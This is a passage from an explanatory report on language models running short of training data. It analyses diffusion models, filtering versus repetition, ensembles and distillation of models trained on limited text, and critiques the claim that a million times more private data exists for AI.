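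The main criticism is that the ordinary models had too little regularization. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained 600-million-parameter models for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on six tests.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 46.8% |
| Ordinary model with randomly masked input | 48.0% |
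| Diffusion model | 48.1% |
| Ordinary model with stronger weight decay | 50.0% |
| Ordinary model with dropout | 51.3% |

Masking the input of an ordinary model gave it nearly all the benefit of diffusion. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped it more. Both diffusion teams had tried dropout, with less success. Prabhudesai and colleagues applied it only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and where Gao and colleagues also found little benefit. Ni and colleagues applied it more broadly, and it helped, but not enough to match diffusion. Their models were larger, and their diffusion models were still improving when training ended, so the dispute remains open.

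A second criticism is that the two kinds of model have different training objectives, so their losses are not directly comparable. Vicentino (2026) notes this in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, and Ni and colleagues acknowledge it too. In principle, the mismatch should make diffusion models look worse, because their reported loss is an upper bound on the true value. Test scores avoid the problem, and Prabhudesai and colleagues still found that diffusion models did better on most tests.

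The case for varying the prediction task is stronger than the case for diffusion itself. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained an ordinary model on the same text in 16 different token orders, its loss came close to that of a diffusion model. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) warns that adding masking to ordinary training can disrupt the early stages if tokens are hidden uniformly from the start.

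### Stricter filtering or more repetition

A stricter filter leaves better text but less of it, so a developer with a fixed training budget has to repeat what remains more often. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with models that had 4.2 billion parameters and a budget of 84 billion tokens. They kept the quarter of about 178 billion tokens that another language model predicted best, and trained on it for nearly two passes. This improved performance on language tasks, but removing near-duplicates, which left 21 billion tokens for four passes, did not. The researchers recommended filtering only noisy datasets.

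Chai and Xiong's formula can estimate how much the extra repetition caused by filtering increases loss, although they did not study filtering. Suppose a developer has just enough unfiltered text for one pass. If a filter keeps 1/k of it, the developer needs k passes, and z = k(k − 1)N/D, where D is the total number of training tokens. The table shows the resulting increase in loss.

| Share of text kept | Passes | At 20 tokens per parameter | At 200 tokens per parameter |
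|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 0.005 | 0.0004 |
| A quarter | 4 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| An eighth | 8 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| A sixteenth | 16 | 0.80 | 0.07 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, keeping a quarter of the text does little harm, but keeping an eighth does harm equal to over 40% of the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute in the first section's example. Filters can be much stricter for overtrained models because these have fewer parameters per token. These figures come from small models trained without regularization, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact values.

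The filter is worth using only if the better text improves the model more than the repetition harms it. Held-out loss is a poor measure of that improvement. When Ni and colleagues trained models on text of low, medium and high quality, the medium-quality text gave the lowest held-out loss, but higher-quality text led to better test scores.

The best filter also depends on how much compute the developer has. A developer that makes two passes over its filtered text will need eight if it trains on four times as many tokens, so larger training runs favour looser filters. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that 10% to 40% of web text is usable, but that share could rise as compute grows, because developers will have more reason to use text they now discard.

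A compromise is to repeat only the best text. Chai and Xiong took half of a model's training tokens from a subset that they repeated, and used fresh text for the rest. Showing the subset twice raised the loss by at most about 0.01. Showing it eight times raised the loss of a model with 1.2 billion parameters by about 0.06 on web text. Developers can also have a model rephrase the best text instead of repeating it word for word, as a later section describes.

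Adding code is another option. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced half of the training text with Python code without hurting performance on language tasks. But code won't double the supply for the largest models, since Cummins counted less than 1 trillion tokens of public code.

### How much less text people need

People learn language from far fewer words than models do. Someone who hears and reads 10 million words a year, a generous figure for a young child, takes in 200 million by age 20, or about 270 million tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more than 100,000 times as many tokens.

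Current methods are far less data-efficient than humans. Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model for 480 passes over 1 billion tokens, almost four times as many as the 20-year-old has taken in. It scored 33% on MMLU, compared with 29% for an ordinary model. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, on which guessing scores 25%.

One objection to the comparison is that people don't start from nothing, because evolution has shaped their brains. The human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, while Qwen3's training text takes up about 144 terabytes, so genes can't contain a substitute for all that text. They could still supply a brain structure and a way of learning that need less text. Researchers might find something similar for machines without any new text, but the human brain took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

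People also learn through their senses. By a common rough estimate, the eyes send the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, a four-year-old has received some 70 terabytes of visual data, about half the size of Qwen3's training text. But much of this data is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak fluently, so sight can't explain most of the difference in language learning. Touch, hearing and conversation may explain some of it.

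Another objection is that pre-training resembles evolution more than childhood. A trained model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, so it may be fairer to compare a child's learning with what a model learns after pre-training. The 100,000-fold gap would then be a poor measure of how efficiently models learn new things, but developers would still need trillions of tokens to produce such a model.

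If evolution and the senses accounted for a factor of 100, a gap of more than 1,000-fold would remain. The 2023 formula gives only about a tenfold gain for 16 passes, and even that is probably optimistic. So data efficiency may have a lot of room to improve, but the human example doesn't show which training method would improve it or how much compute that would take.

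## Can several models learn more from the same text than one?

Several models trained on the same text can together learn more from it than the best single model does. Kim and colleagues estimate that, with unlimited compute, averaging many well-trained models would match what standard training achieves with 5.17 times as much text. Better training of a single model accounts for a factor of 2.29, so combining models contributes another factor of about 2.3. They extrapolated these figures from small experiments.

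### Stopping a single model from overfitting

Kim and colleagues studied how good a model a developer could train with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. Their standard recipe repeated the text, enlarged the model and kept weight decay at 0.1, a common default since GPT-3. More repetition and larger models soon stopped helping much. A model with 300 million parameters overfitted after too many passes over the text, and making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1. The best standard model, with 600 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.75.

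The 1.4-billion-parameter model mentioned in the first section might have done poorly because of its unusual shape, with fewer layers than the 600-million-parameter model. For the ICLR 2026 conference version of the study, Kim and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters in normal proportions. These also overfitted without stronger regularization.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. A weight stays large only if training keeps pushing it in the same direction. Patterns found throughout the text do this at nearly every step, while a quirk of one passage does so only when that passage comes up again. At the peak learning rate that suited the larger models, a weight decay of 0.1 removes 0.01% of each weight per step, and a weight decay of 3.2 removes 0.32%.

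| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

The larger models thus needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. Gao and colleagues also found that a weight decay of 0.1 was too weak to prevent overfitting on repeated text. Their results improved when they raised it to 0.3, and again at 0.5.

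Kim and colleagues tuned each model size separately, changing one setting at a time until no single change lowered the loss. When they instead kept the smallest model's weight decay for all sizes, the loss no longer fell steadily as models grew. With separate tuning, it closely followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions.

### Why averaging lowers the loss

An ensemble can get below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues averaged the models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the models' probabilities for each token, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. For any token of text,

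loss of the ensemble = average loss of its members + ln Z

Z is the sum of the geometric means over the whole vocabulary, before rescaling. A geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary mean, and the ordinary means add up to 1, so Z is at most 1 and ln Z is at most 0. The ensemble therefore never does worse than its members on average, and it gains most where they disagree.

Suppose two models both give the correct token a probability of one half but favour different wrong tokens.

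| Next token | Model 1 | Model 2 | Geometric mean | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Wrong token A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Wrong token B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Each model alone has a loss of 0.69 on this token, and the ensemble has a loss of 0.59. The ensemble's loss is lower because the models make different mistakes, which partly cancel, while both give the correct token substantial probability.

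Mistakes that all members share do not cancel. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, derive a formula for this in a simplified model with squared error. For an ensemble of K members, it has the form

L = S + V/K

S is the error that the members share, including error from the limited data, and V is the error that varies between them. The paper also shows that a language model's loss should fall in roughly the same way.

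The experiments fit the formula well. A 300-million-parameter model with the best settings had a loss of 3.57, and the fitted limit for an ensemble of such models was 3.34, so V is about 0.23. By the formula, an ensemble of three should reach a loss of about 3.42. Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of three beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

Models that do worse on their own can make a better large ensemble. Kim and colleagues improved their ensembles by doubling the number of passes over the data and halving the weight decay, which makes each member overfit slightly. A 300-million-parameter model trained this way had a loss of 3.71 alone, 0.14 worse than before, but the limit for an ensemble fell from 3.34 to 3.27. By the formula, overfitted members give a lower loss once the ensemble has more than about three of them. In Yang and colleagues' simplified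 model, the part of the error that varies between members grows during long training, while the part they share stays bounded. This would explain why members of an ensemble can train for longer.

### Which differences between members matter

The members in these experiments had the same size, settings and text, and differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they processed the text. Kim and colleagues found that either difference alone gave most of the benefit, and that varying the order helped more. The losses of separately trained models typically varied by only about 0.008, so models that are equally good overall can still make mistakes different enough for combining them to help.

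Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) offer a theory of why several models can learn more from the same data than one. Often several clues in the data point to the same answer, and once a model has learned one of them, training does little to teach it the rest. For example, a model might recognize a legal document by its vocabulary or by its layout. Models that start with different weights may learn different clues, and an ensemble can use them all.

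Training the models independently seems essential. In an early experiment, Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly to improve their combined prediction, and the combined loss was only 0.02 lower than a single model's. A mixture of experts, whose sub-networks also train together, did only slightly better than an ordinary model. With 300 million active parameters, it reached a loss of 3.577, against 3.587 for the ordinary model in the ICLR version.

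When the weights of independently trained models were averaged, the merged models scored about 35% on three tests, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. A single model scored 58%. As in the toy example in the first section, the models had learned to do similar things with incompatible weights.

### Converting lower loss into data saved

Kim and colleagues assumed unlimited compute, so they compared methods by the loss each approaches as models grow or ensembles gain members. For ensembles, they fitted a curve of loss against the number of members at each of four model sizes, then fitted another curve through the four limits. That curve levels off at 3.17, their estimate of the loss for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models.

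To convert these losses into data, they repeated the experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. For each method, they fitted

L = E + A/D^α

where D is the number of unique tokens. The exponents α fell between 0.23 and 0.24, and the floors E between 1.89 and 1.96. If all methods share the same α and E, the standard recipe needs D′ tokens to match a better method trained on D tokens, where

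D′/D = ((L_standard − E) / (L_better − E))^(1/α)

With E = 1.92 and α = 0.235, near the middle of those ranges, the full ensemble gives

((3.75 − 1.92) / (3.17 − 1.92))^4.26 ≈ 5.1

This is close to the published figure of 5.17, which was calculated from the curve for the standard recipe. Table entries marked "about" were calculated with the same formula because the study gives only a loss or only a multiple for them.

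| Trained on 200 million tokens | Loss | Equivalent amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | 3.75 | 1 times |
| One 300-million-parameter model, tuned | 3.57 | about 1.6 times |
| One infinitely large model, tuned (extrapolated) | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Eight 300-million-parameter models | 3.32 | about 3.1 times |
| Five 1.4-billion-parameter models | about 3.26 | 3.75 times |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models (extrapolated) | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

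The largest gain they measured directly is therefore 3.75 times. The best tuned single model they trained had a multiple of 2.09, so the ensemble added a factor of 1.8. This factor might be smaller against a stronger single model, for example one trained with dropout. They did not try dropout, which helped single models more than weight decay did in Gao and colleagues' tests.

The extrapolated limits are less certain. Each data curve has three constants fitted to only four points, so a close fit is weak evidence. When Kim and colleagues refitted the single-model curve with different random seeds, its limit moved by at most 0.02. An error that large in the ensemble's limit would change its multiple by about 7%. The single-model curve also predicted the losses of the two new models in the ICLR version to within 0.01. Neither check covers the further extrapolation to infinitely large ensemble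 members, and the researchers advise taking the limits "with a grain of salt".

It is harder to judge whether the multiple would hold for much larger datasets. At 10 trillion tokens, the curves with a shared floor give a loss of 2.064 for the standard recipe and 2.018 for the ensemble. The difference of about 0.05 is smaller than the spread of 0.07 between the fitted floors, so the prediction that the saving persists depends on assuming that every method has the same floor. That assumption is plausible, since a perfect method with unlimited data would reduce the loss to the true unpredictability of text, but the experiments can't confirm it.

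If a fivefold saving did persist, it would delay the shortage by about two years, assuming demand for text grows 2.2-fold a year. The delay would add to the benefit from repetition, because the standard recipe already makes several passes.

### Putting an ensemble into one small model

Kim and colleagues used distillation to avoid the computation needed to run an ensemble. They had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without any prompt, then trained a new model of the same size on one part real text to nine parts generated text. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained without distillation. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement, a gain equivalent to having about 2.8 times as much data.

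The student learned more when each teacher wrote its own text than when the teachers generated text jointly as an ensemble. The student made 16 passes over the real text and trained on about 33 billion tokens, including repeats. Training the teachers, generating the text and training the student took about 27 times as much compute as training one tuned model of the student's size, assuming each teacher made 32 passes.

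Even with a single teacher, distillation can produce a student that outperforms it. A teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student of the same size with a loss of 3.43. The student also had to train on the real text, because without it the loss was 4.07, worse than the teacher's. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the improvement to the student combining what it learns from the teacher with what it learns on its own, like an ensemble of two.

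### Results on tests and in mathematics

The improvements in loss came with higher scores on simple tests. Kim and colleagues measured average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of school science and everyday physical knowledge, which they had not used while developing their methods. The best standard model scored 55.3%, and the ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models scored 64.4%. The reported 9% improvement is the difference between these scores in percentage points.

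The ICLR version added four tests. Across all seven, the average score rose from 40.7% to 47.5%. On the two hardest, every model scored near or below chance, so the tests show little about whether ensembles help small models reason.

The largest reported data saving, 17.5 times, comes from training an existing model further on mathematics. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters, on only 4 billion tokens of a 73-billion-token dataset of mathematical web text. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

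| Further training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, reference settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| The same, with four passes | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of four such models | 40.4% |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, reference settings | 39.2% |

The ensembles beat a model trained on the full dataset, but the comparison favours them. Smaller batches, meaning fewer tokens per adjustment of the weights, improved the result by almost 4 points before the researchers repeated any text or combined any models. They did not use smaller batches for the run on 73 billion tokens, which might also have improved with them. Part of the 17.5-fold saving therefore comes from better settings.

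The result is still useful in practice, because the ensemble of four took slightly less training compute than the run it beat. Its four models each made four passes over 4 billion tokens, which comes to 64 billion tokens processed. Merging eight models by averaging their weights also worked here. It gave 41.3%, better than the ensemble, and the merged model takes an eighth of the compute to run. Merging probably worked because all eight started from the same trained model, so their weights still corresponded.

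### What the recipe would cost at 10 trillion tokens

Pre-training from scratch takes much more compute, because the recipe uses very large models relative to the amount of text. Each model in the five-model ensemble had 7 parameters per token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio. Keeping that ratio at 10 trillion tokens, which is 50,000 times as much text, would make each model 50,000 times larger. Compute would then grow by a factor of 50,000², or 2.5 billion.

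| Method at 10 trillion unique tokens | Total parameters | Passes | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model at the Chinchilla ratio | 0.5 trillion | 1 | 3 × 10^25 |
| One large model, strongly regularized | 70 trillion | 8 | 3.4 × 10^28 |
| Ensemble of five large models | 350 trillion | 16 | 3.4 × 10^29 |

The ensemble would take almost 700 times as much compute as the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a developer could train it in about four years. The single regularized model would be feasible sooner, because it would take fewer than the 5 × 10^28 operations that Epoch expects the largest run to use in 2028.

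Distillation would not solve the problem. Scaled up in the same way, the eight-model version would take about 4 × 10^29 operations. Its student model would have 15 trillion parameters, nine times as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

A developer could use smaller models, but the gain would probably shrink. At 200 million tokens, even an unlimited ensemble of 150-million-parameter models fell short of the limit for a single large model. Those small models had 15 times as many parameters per token as the Chinchilla rule recommends. The largest known compute budget would be enough to train one model at the Chinchilla ratio for 16 passes over 10 trillion tokens, leaving none for an ensemble.

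### Replications and successors in 2026

Ensembles can be worthwhile even when compute is limited. Yang and colleagues trained models on up to 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a web dataset. An ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 lower than a single model that was twice as wide as each member and took the same compute to train. This result contrasts with some theoretical models, in which enlarging one model does at least as well as adding members to an ensemble.

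The highest claimed saving comes from Q Labs' public benchmark, in which entrants train on 100 million tokens with no limit on compute. In March 2026, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency from an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models with 18 billion parameters in total. Someone who appears to be one of the project's makers wrote in a forum discussion that it had adopted strong regularization and ensembling from Kim and colleagues.

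The tenfold figure isn't directly comparable with 5.17, because the baseline, dataset and training methods differ. Entrants also compete for the lowest loss on held-out text, which can favour methods that happen to suit that text. The ensemble has 180 parameters per token; at that ratio, an ensemble trained on 10 trillion tokens would have 1,800 trillion parameters. A later method for the benchmark reduces the training needed by collecting several models from each training run and training each one partly to imitate the one before. It matched a strong ensemble with about a fifth as many passes.

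With a limited budget, a developer has to divide compute between larger models, more passes and more members. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, write the cost as

C = 6UNRM

for U unique tokens, N parameters per model, R passes and M members. They fitted formulas for the best settings to smaller runs, then tested them at up to 12 times the compute. On 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe by Lovelace and colleagues, which kept weight decay fixed, reached its lowest loss of 3.35 at 10^19 operations and got worse with more compute. The new recipe reached 3.27 at the same cost and less than 3.20 with ten times as much compute.

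Their formula for weight decay also exposes a gap in what researchers know about larger datasets. It makes the best weight decay proportional to

N^0.398 R^0.660 / U^0.870

so larger models and more passes call for stronger decay, and more text for weaker decay. Going from 200 million to 10 trillion tokens at a fixed ratio of parameters to tokens, with the same number of passes, would reduce the best weight decay about 165-fold. Kim and colleagues found that it stayed near 0.8 when they scaled models and data together. The two teams used different optimizers, the procedures that adjust the weights, which may explain the disagreement. Neither pre-trained a model from scratch on more than 1.6 billion unique tokens of web text, so a developer with trillions would have to find the right setting again.

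## Is there a million times more data than AI uses?

Each year the world generates about a billion times as many bytes of data as the largest AI training sets contain. But most of that data consists of copies, video or machine readings, and less than 2% is kept into the next year. All stored text, including private email and messages, comes to only about 55 times the largest disclosed text dataset.

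### The argument that AI lacks access to data

Trask and Strahm argue that data is plentiful but AI developers lack access to it, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), an essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Both work at OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for using private data without exposing it. OpenMined made the same case in a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*. The organization builds the kind of tools it recommends, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

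Trask and Strahm start from the history of AI, in which large new datasets came before many advances. Examples include ImageNet, a collection of labelled images that transformed image recognition, and the web text behind OpenAI's GPT models. They also cite DeepMind's programs for Atari games and Go, which generated much of their own data by playing. These examples support the view that progress needs data, but not the view that the data has to come from private owners.

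They say owners hold data back because a buyer gets a copy and can reuse it, resell it or compete with the seller. OpenMined adds that an owner has to support either every prediction a model might ever make or none of them. A hospital might want its records to help doctors diagnose cancer but not to help insurers guess who has it. Once a developer has trained a model on the records, the hospital can't make that choice.

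Ordinary training makes the choice difficult because it blends what a model learns from every source into the same weights. OpenMined compares this to addition, where nobody can tell from a total of 7 whether the original numbers were 1 and 6 or 2 and 5.

The proposed remedy is attribution-based control, a design in which data owners choose which predictions their data supports and users choose which sources they rely on. This would require a model to keep its knowledge divided by source. OpenMined expects most owners would then contribute to at least some predictions. Trask and Strahm want the US government to fund such systems' development, as it once funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

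### Where the million comes from

Trask and Strahm describe the world's data as over a million times larger than the training data of today's leading models. The position paper puts the difference at six orders of magnitude, which is the same thing. Yet the figures in the two works give three very different ratios. (A terabyte is 10^12 bytes, a petabyte 10^15 and a zettabyte 10^21.)

| Comparison | Calculation | Ratio |
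|---|---|---|
| Words people produce in a year, against the largest training set | 55 quadrillion ÷ 20 trillion tokens | 2,750 |
| The world's data, against the Internet Archive | 180 zettabytes ÷ 100 petabytes | 1.8 million |
| The world's data, against the largest training set | 180 zettabytes ÷ 180 terabytes | 1 billion |

Trask and Strahm say that a million times more data exists than the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages and other media, holds, and a billion times more than GPT-4 was trained on. The Archive isn't a training set, so the million doesn't measure how much more data exists than AI uses. By their own numbers, it is a thousand times too low if data is counted in bytes and several hundred times too high if it is counted in words.

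The position paper mixes the two kinds of ratio. It claims six orders of magnitude in its abstract, but says in its introduction that frontier models use less than 0.03% of the data in existence. That share implies a ratio of just over 3,000, close to the first row of the table.

The size of the training sets is a smaller source of error. The 180 terabytes come from multiplying 30 trillion tokens, the count Trask and Strahm give for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, by 6 bytes per token. Using Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens or Inkling's 45 trillion instead would barely change the comparison.

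### What the 180 zettabytes measure

The figure of 180 zettabytes matches a forecast in IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* (2021). IDC, a market-research firm, estimated that the world created or copied 64.2 zettabytes in 2020 and expected growth of 23% a year. Five years of that growth gives

64.2 × 1.23^5 ≈ 181 zettabytes in 2025

This figure is for a single year. *The Digitization of the World* (Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning, 2018), an IDC white paper sponsored by the disk maker Seagate, defines the measure as all the new data that devices capture, create or copy in a given year. Trask and Strahm treat it as a total built up over time, writing that people and organizations "have digitized" this much. They also call it private data, although it includes television broadcasts and public videos.

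Most of the data disappears quickly. According to IDC, less than 2% of the data from 2020 survived into 2021. At that rate, the world would keep less than 3.6 of the 180 zettabytes.

The world couldn't store all 180 zettabytes. IDC put total storage capacity at 6.7 zettabytes in 2020 and expected it to grow 19.2% a year, which gives about 16 zettabytes in 2025. StorageNewsletter's *Total WW Storage Data at 6.8ZB in 2020, Up 17% From 2019* (2020) includes an earlier, lower forecast, apparently also from IDC, of 8.9 zettabytes for 2024. Capacity includes empty space, so the amount of stored data is smaller still.

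Trask and Strahm give a range of 180 to 200 zettabytes. The upper figure matches a prediction by Morgan (2024) in *The World Will Store 200 Zettabytes Of Data By 2025*, a press release sponsored by a security company. Morgan had made the same prediction in 2020, with a different sponsor. The prediction does refer to stored data, but it is about 12 times the total storage capacity that IDC's forecast implies.

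IDC counts copies as well as original data, so a film that a million households stream counts about a million times. In 2020, IDC estimated that the world produced one unit of original data for every nine that people copied or consumed. *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (Larini, 2026), a presentation by IDC's chief executive, still describes only one tenth of data as original. It gives a figure for 2025 of 6.9 petabytes a second, or about 218 zettabytes for the year, a fifth more than the older forecast.

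Video probably accounts for more than half of the total, but IDC sorts data by purpose, so the exact share is unclear. In 2020, IDC expected entertainment, such as television, films and games, to make up 40% of all data by 2024. Another 29% would come from computers, servers and devices with built-in sensors. If IDC was still using the 2018 white paper's categories, the remaining 31% would be voice and non-entertainment images, including surveillance footage and medical scans.

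Even after these corrections, the ratio in bytes is far above a million. Sixteen zettabytes is about 90 million times 180 terabytes, and if only a tenth of it is original, the ratio is still 9 million. The claim is weak because it uses bytes, which measure how much space data takes up, to estimate how much a language model could learn from it.

### How much of the data is language

The position paper also gives two contradictory figures for text. It says that people create over 1,850 trillion tokens a day through email and instant messages alone, but about 150 trillion a day in total. Both numbers come from Cummins's 2024 post on Educating Silicon, and the paper misreports both.

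The 1,850 trillion tokens are all the email and messages in storage, accumulated over years. Cummins estimated the daily volume at about 0.5 trillion words of email and 0.6 trillion words of messages, or roughly 1.5 trillion tokens. The position paper's daily figure is therefore more than a thousand times too high.

The 150 trillion tokens a day are mostly speech. Cummins assumed that 90% of the world's 8.1 billion people are old enough to talk and that each says about 16,000 words a day. That gives about 115 trillion words, or 150 trillion tokens. Over a year, this adds up to the 55 quadrillion tokens that the position paper labels "human-generated text". Cummins estimated that only about 1% of these tokens are recorded, mostly as email and messages.

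The next table compares his estimates with Qwen3's dataset.

| Language | Tokens (trillions) | Multiple of Qwen3's dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Email and messages written in a year | 550 | 15 |
| Phone calls in a year, if someone recorded them all | 900 | 26 |
| All stored text, public and private | 2,000 | 55 |
| All speech in a year | 55,000 | 1,500 |
| All speech since 1800 | 4,000,000 | 110,000 |
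| All speech in human history | 8,000,000 | 220,000 |

A dataset a million times the size of Qwen3's training data would contain over four times as many words as people have ever spoken, so most of the data behind the claim must be something other than language.

The realistic gain is still large. If demand for text keeps growing 2.2-fold a year, it would rise from the size of Qwen3's dataset to the size of all stored text in about five years. But most of that text is private email and messages, which developers may never be able to use. Cummins thought private documents, such as company memos, add little to the total because people write far more emails.

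### What private data could teach a model

Trask and Strahm base their argument on the quality of the data as well as its quantity. They point to health records, financial transactions, sensor readings and unpublished research, and argue that organizations keep such data accurate because they depend on it.

Some of this information is hard to find in public text. A hospital's records show what happened to ordinary patients, including those whose treatment failed. A laboratory's files include the failed experiments that journals mostly leave out. A model trained on such data could learn things that more web text wouldn't teach it.

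The argument about accuracy is weaker, because organizations check data for their own purposes. A hospital may check a billing code carefully to make sure the insurer pays, even if the code describes the patient's illness only roughly. Records in scanned handwriting, or in formats that only one machine can read, would also need a lot of work before anyone could train a model on them.

The amount of valuable text may be modest. If every person in the world had 10,000 words of medical notes, which is probably generous, the total would be about 108 trillion tokens, or three times Qwen3's dataset. That would be a large gain for medicine, but far short of a millionfold increase.

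Medical data takes up so much space mainly because of images. Reinsel and colleagues quote a healthcare manager who said that a head scan had grown from 2,000 images to over 20,000. Thinner slices might help a model that reads scans, or reveal a small tumour. But the number of patients and diagnoses stays the same, so a language model would learn little more from ten times as many images of the same head.

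Sensor logs have even less information for their size. A thermometer recording an 8-byte reading every second produces about 250 megabytes a year. At Trask and Strahm's 6 bytes per token, that is 42 million tokens, about as many as in 350 books. If the temperature hardly changed, one sentence could describe the whole year. Training a language model on such logs could make it worse, because the model would use part of its limited capacity to predict small changes in temperature.

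Video shows how much the choice of unit matters. A surveillance camera might record 2 megabits, or 250,000 bytes, a second, which would count as about 42,000 tokens at 6 bytes each. Villalobos and colleagues counted a second of video as only 30 tokens. If such footage filled all 16 zettabytes of the world's storage, it would contain 90 million times as many bytes as the largest training set. On their count, it would contain only about 50,000 times as many tokens as Qwen3's dataset, and much of it would show empty corridors and car parks.

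Data that is useless for predicting text can still train other kinds of model. For example, a specialized model could learn to predict engine failures from engine readings and records of when each engine broke down. A language model can also read a sensor log when someone asks about it, without having trained on every log. Rico and Larson (2026), in *Making Sense of Sensors*, study how language models could explain such readings to people without technical training.

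Trask and Strahm's claim is strongest for uses like these. They write that even a small fraction of private data would be extremely valuable for specialized applications, and that point doesn't depend on the 180-zettabyte figure. It is harder to predict how much the same data would improve a general-purpose model. The scaling law describes what happens when a developer adds more text of the same kind, so it can't be used to estimate the value of a billion blood-test results.

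### Why one model could not train on all of it

Suppose, however, that a million times more useful data did exist. Training one model on all of it would take far too much compute. At the Chinchilla ratio, the cost of training on D tokens is

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

A million times more data therefore requires 10^12 (a million squared) times more compute. For Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 4 × 10^26 operations, close to the number used in the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. For a million times as many tokens, it gives 4 × 10^38. If the compute used in the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, developers would need about 17 years to reach that level.

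Trask and Strahm consider whether companies with undisclosed datasets might have 10 to 100 times more data than others. They reply that training on that much data would take 10 to 100 times more compute, which the companies don't appear to use. Those figures are right for a model of fixed size, but a compute-optimal model would need 100 to 10,000 times more compute. The same reasoning is an argument against training one model on the data Trask and Strahm hope to unlock.

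Keeping the model at its present size would take less compute than enlarging it, but it would waste most of the data. Under the scaling law with Epoch AI's constants, a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens has a loss about 0.060 above the minimum for a perfect predictor. Training it on a million times more text would take a million times more compute and remove less than half of this excess, leaving 0.032, because the part caused by the model's finite size would remain.

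OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* claims that ABC could unlock a million times more data and a million times more compute. Even if it did, a single compute-optimal model trained on all that data would need a million times more compute than ABC would provide.

Dividing the data among many models makes the cost more manageable. If n owners hold equal shares and each trains a compute-optimal model on its own share, the total compute is

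n × 0.3(D/n)² = 0.3D²/n

Trask and Strahm count more than 360 million companies worldwide. If these companies split a dataset a million times the size of Qwen3's equally, each would have 100 billion tokens and could train a model with 5 billion parameters. Training all these models would take about 10^30 operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as the largest known training run, but each company would need only about 1/170,000 of the largest run's operations.

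However, using all of these models at once would be impractical. Running ten would take about as many operations per token as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so running 360 million would take about 36 million times as many. A practical system would therefore have to choose a few relevant sources for each question.

Ten such models would have trained on 1 trillion tokens in total, a small fraction of Qwen3's dataset. For any given question, the user would benefit only from the relevant sources, such as records of patients with the same rare disease.

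Small separate models would also be poor at general language. If their data were ordinary text, each company's model would have a loss of 2.22 under the scaling law, compared with 1.87 for a compute-optimal model trained on 36 trillion tokens. The position paper therefore proposes a shared part that learns widespread patterns, such as grammar and logic, and separate parts for knowledge specific to each source. The separate parts could be databases that the system searches when asked a question, so no model has to train on everything in them.

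The title of the position paper claims that existing techniques can solve the data shortage, but OpenMined acknowledges that its design depends on three untested assumptions. These are that neural networks can separate shared knowledge from source-specific knowledge, divide the source-specific part by owner, and efficiently combine shared parts learned from different sources.

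## Can models trained on separate data be combined into one better system?

Combining models trained on separate data usually gives a better system than any one of them, but a worse one than joint training on all the data. The most complete test with language models used FlexOlmo, a design from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit. A public model combined with three separately trained modules achieved about three quarters of the improvement from joint training. Researchers have so far tested such methods with a handful of sources, mostly parts of data that one team already held.

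### Three hypotheses

*AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* presents three untested hypotheses: that developers can separate general knowledge from source-specific knowledge, that they can divide the source-specific part by source, and that they can efficiently combine general parts learned from different sources.

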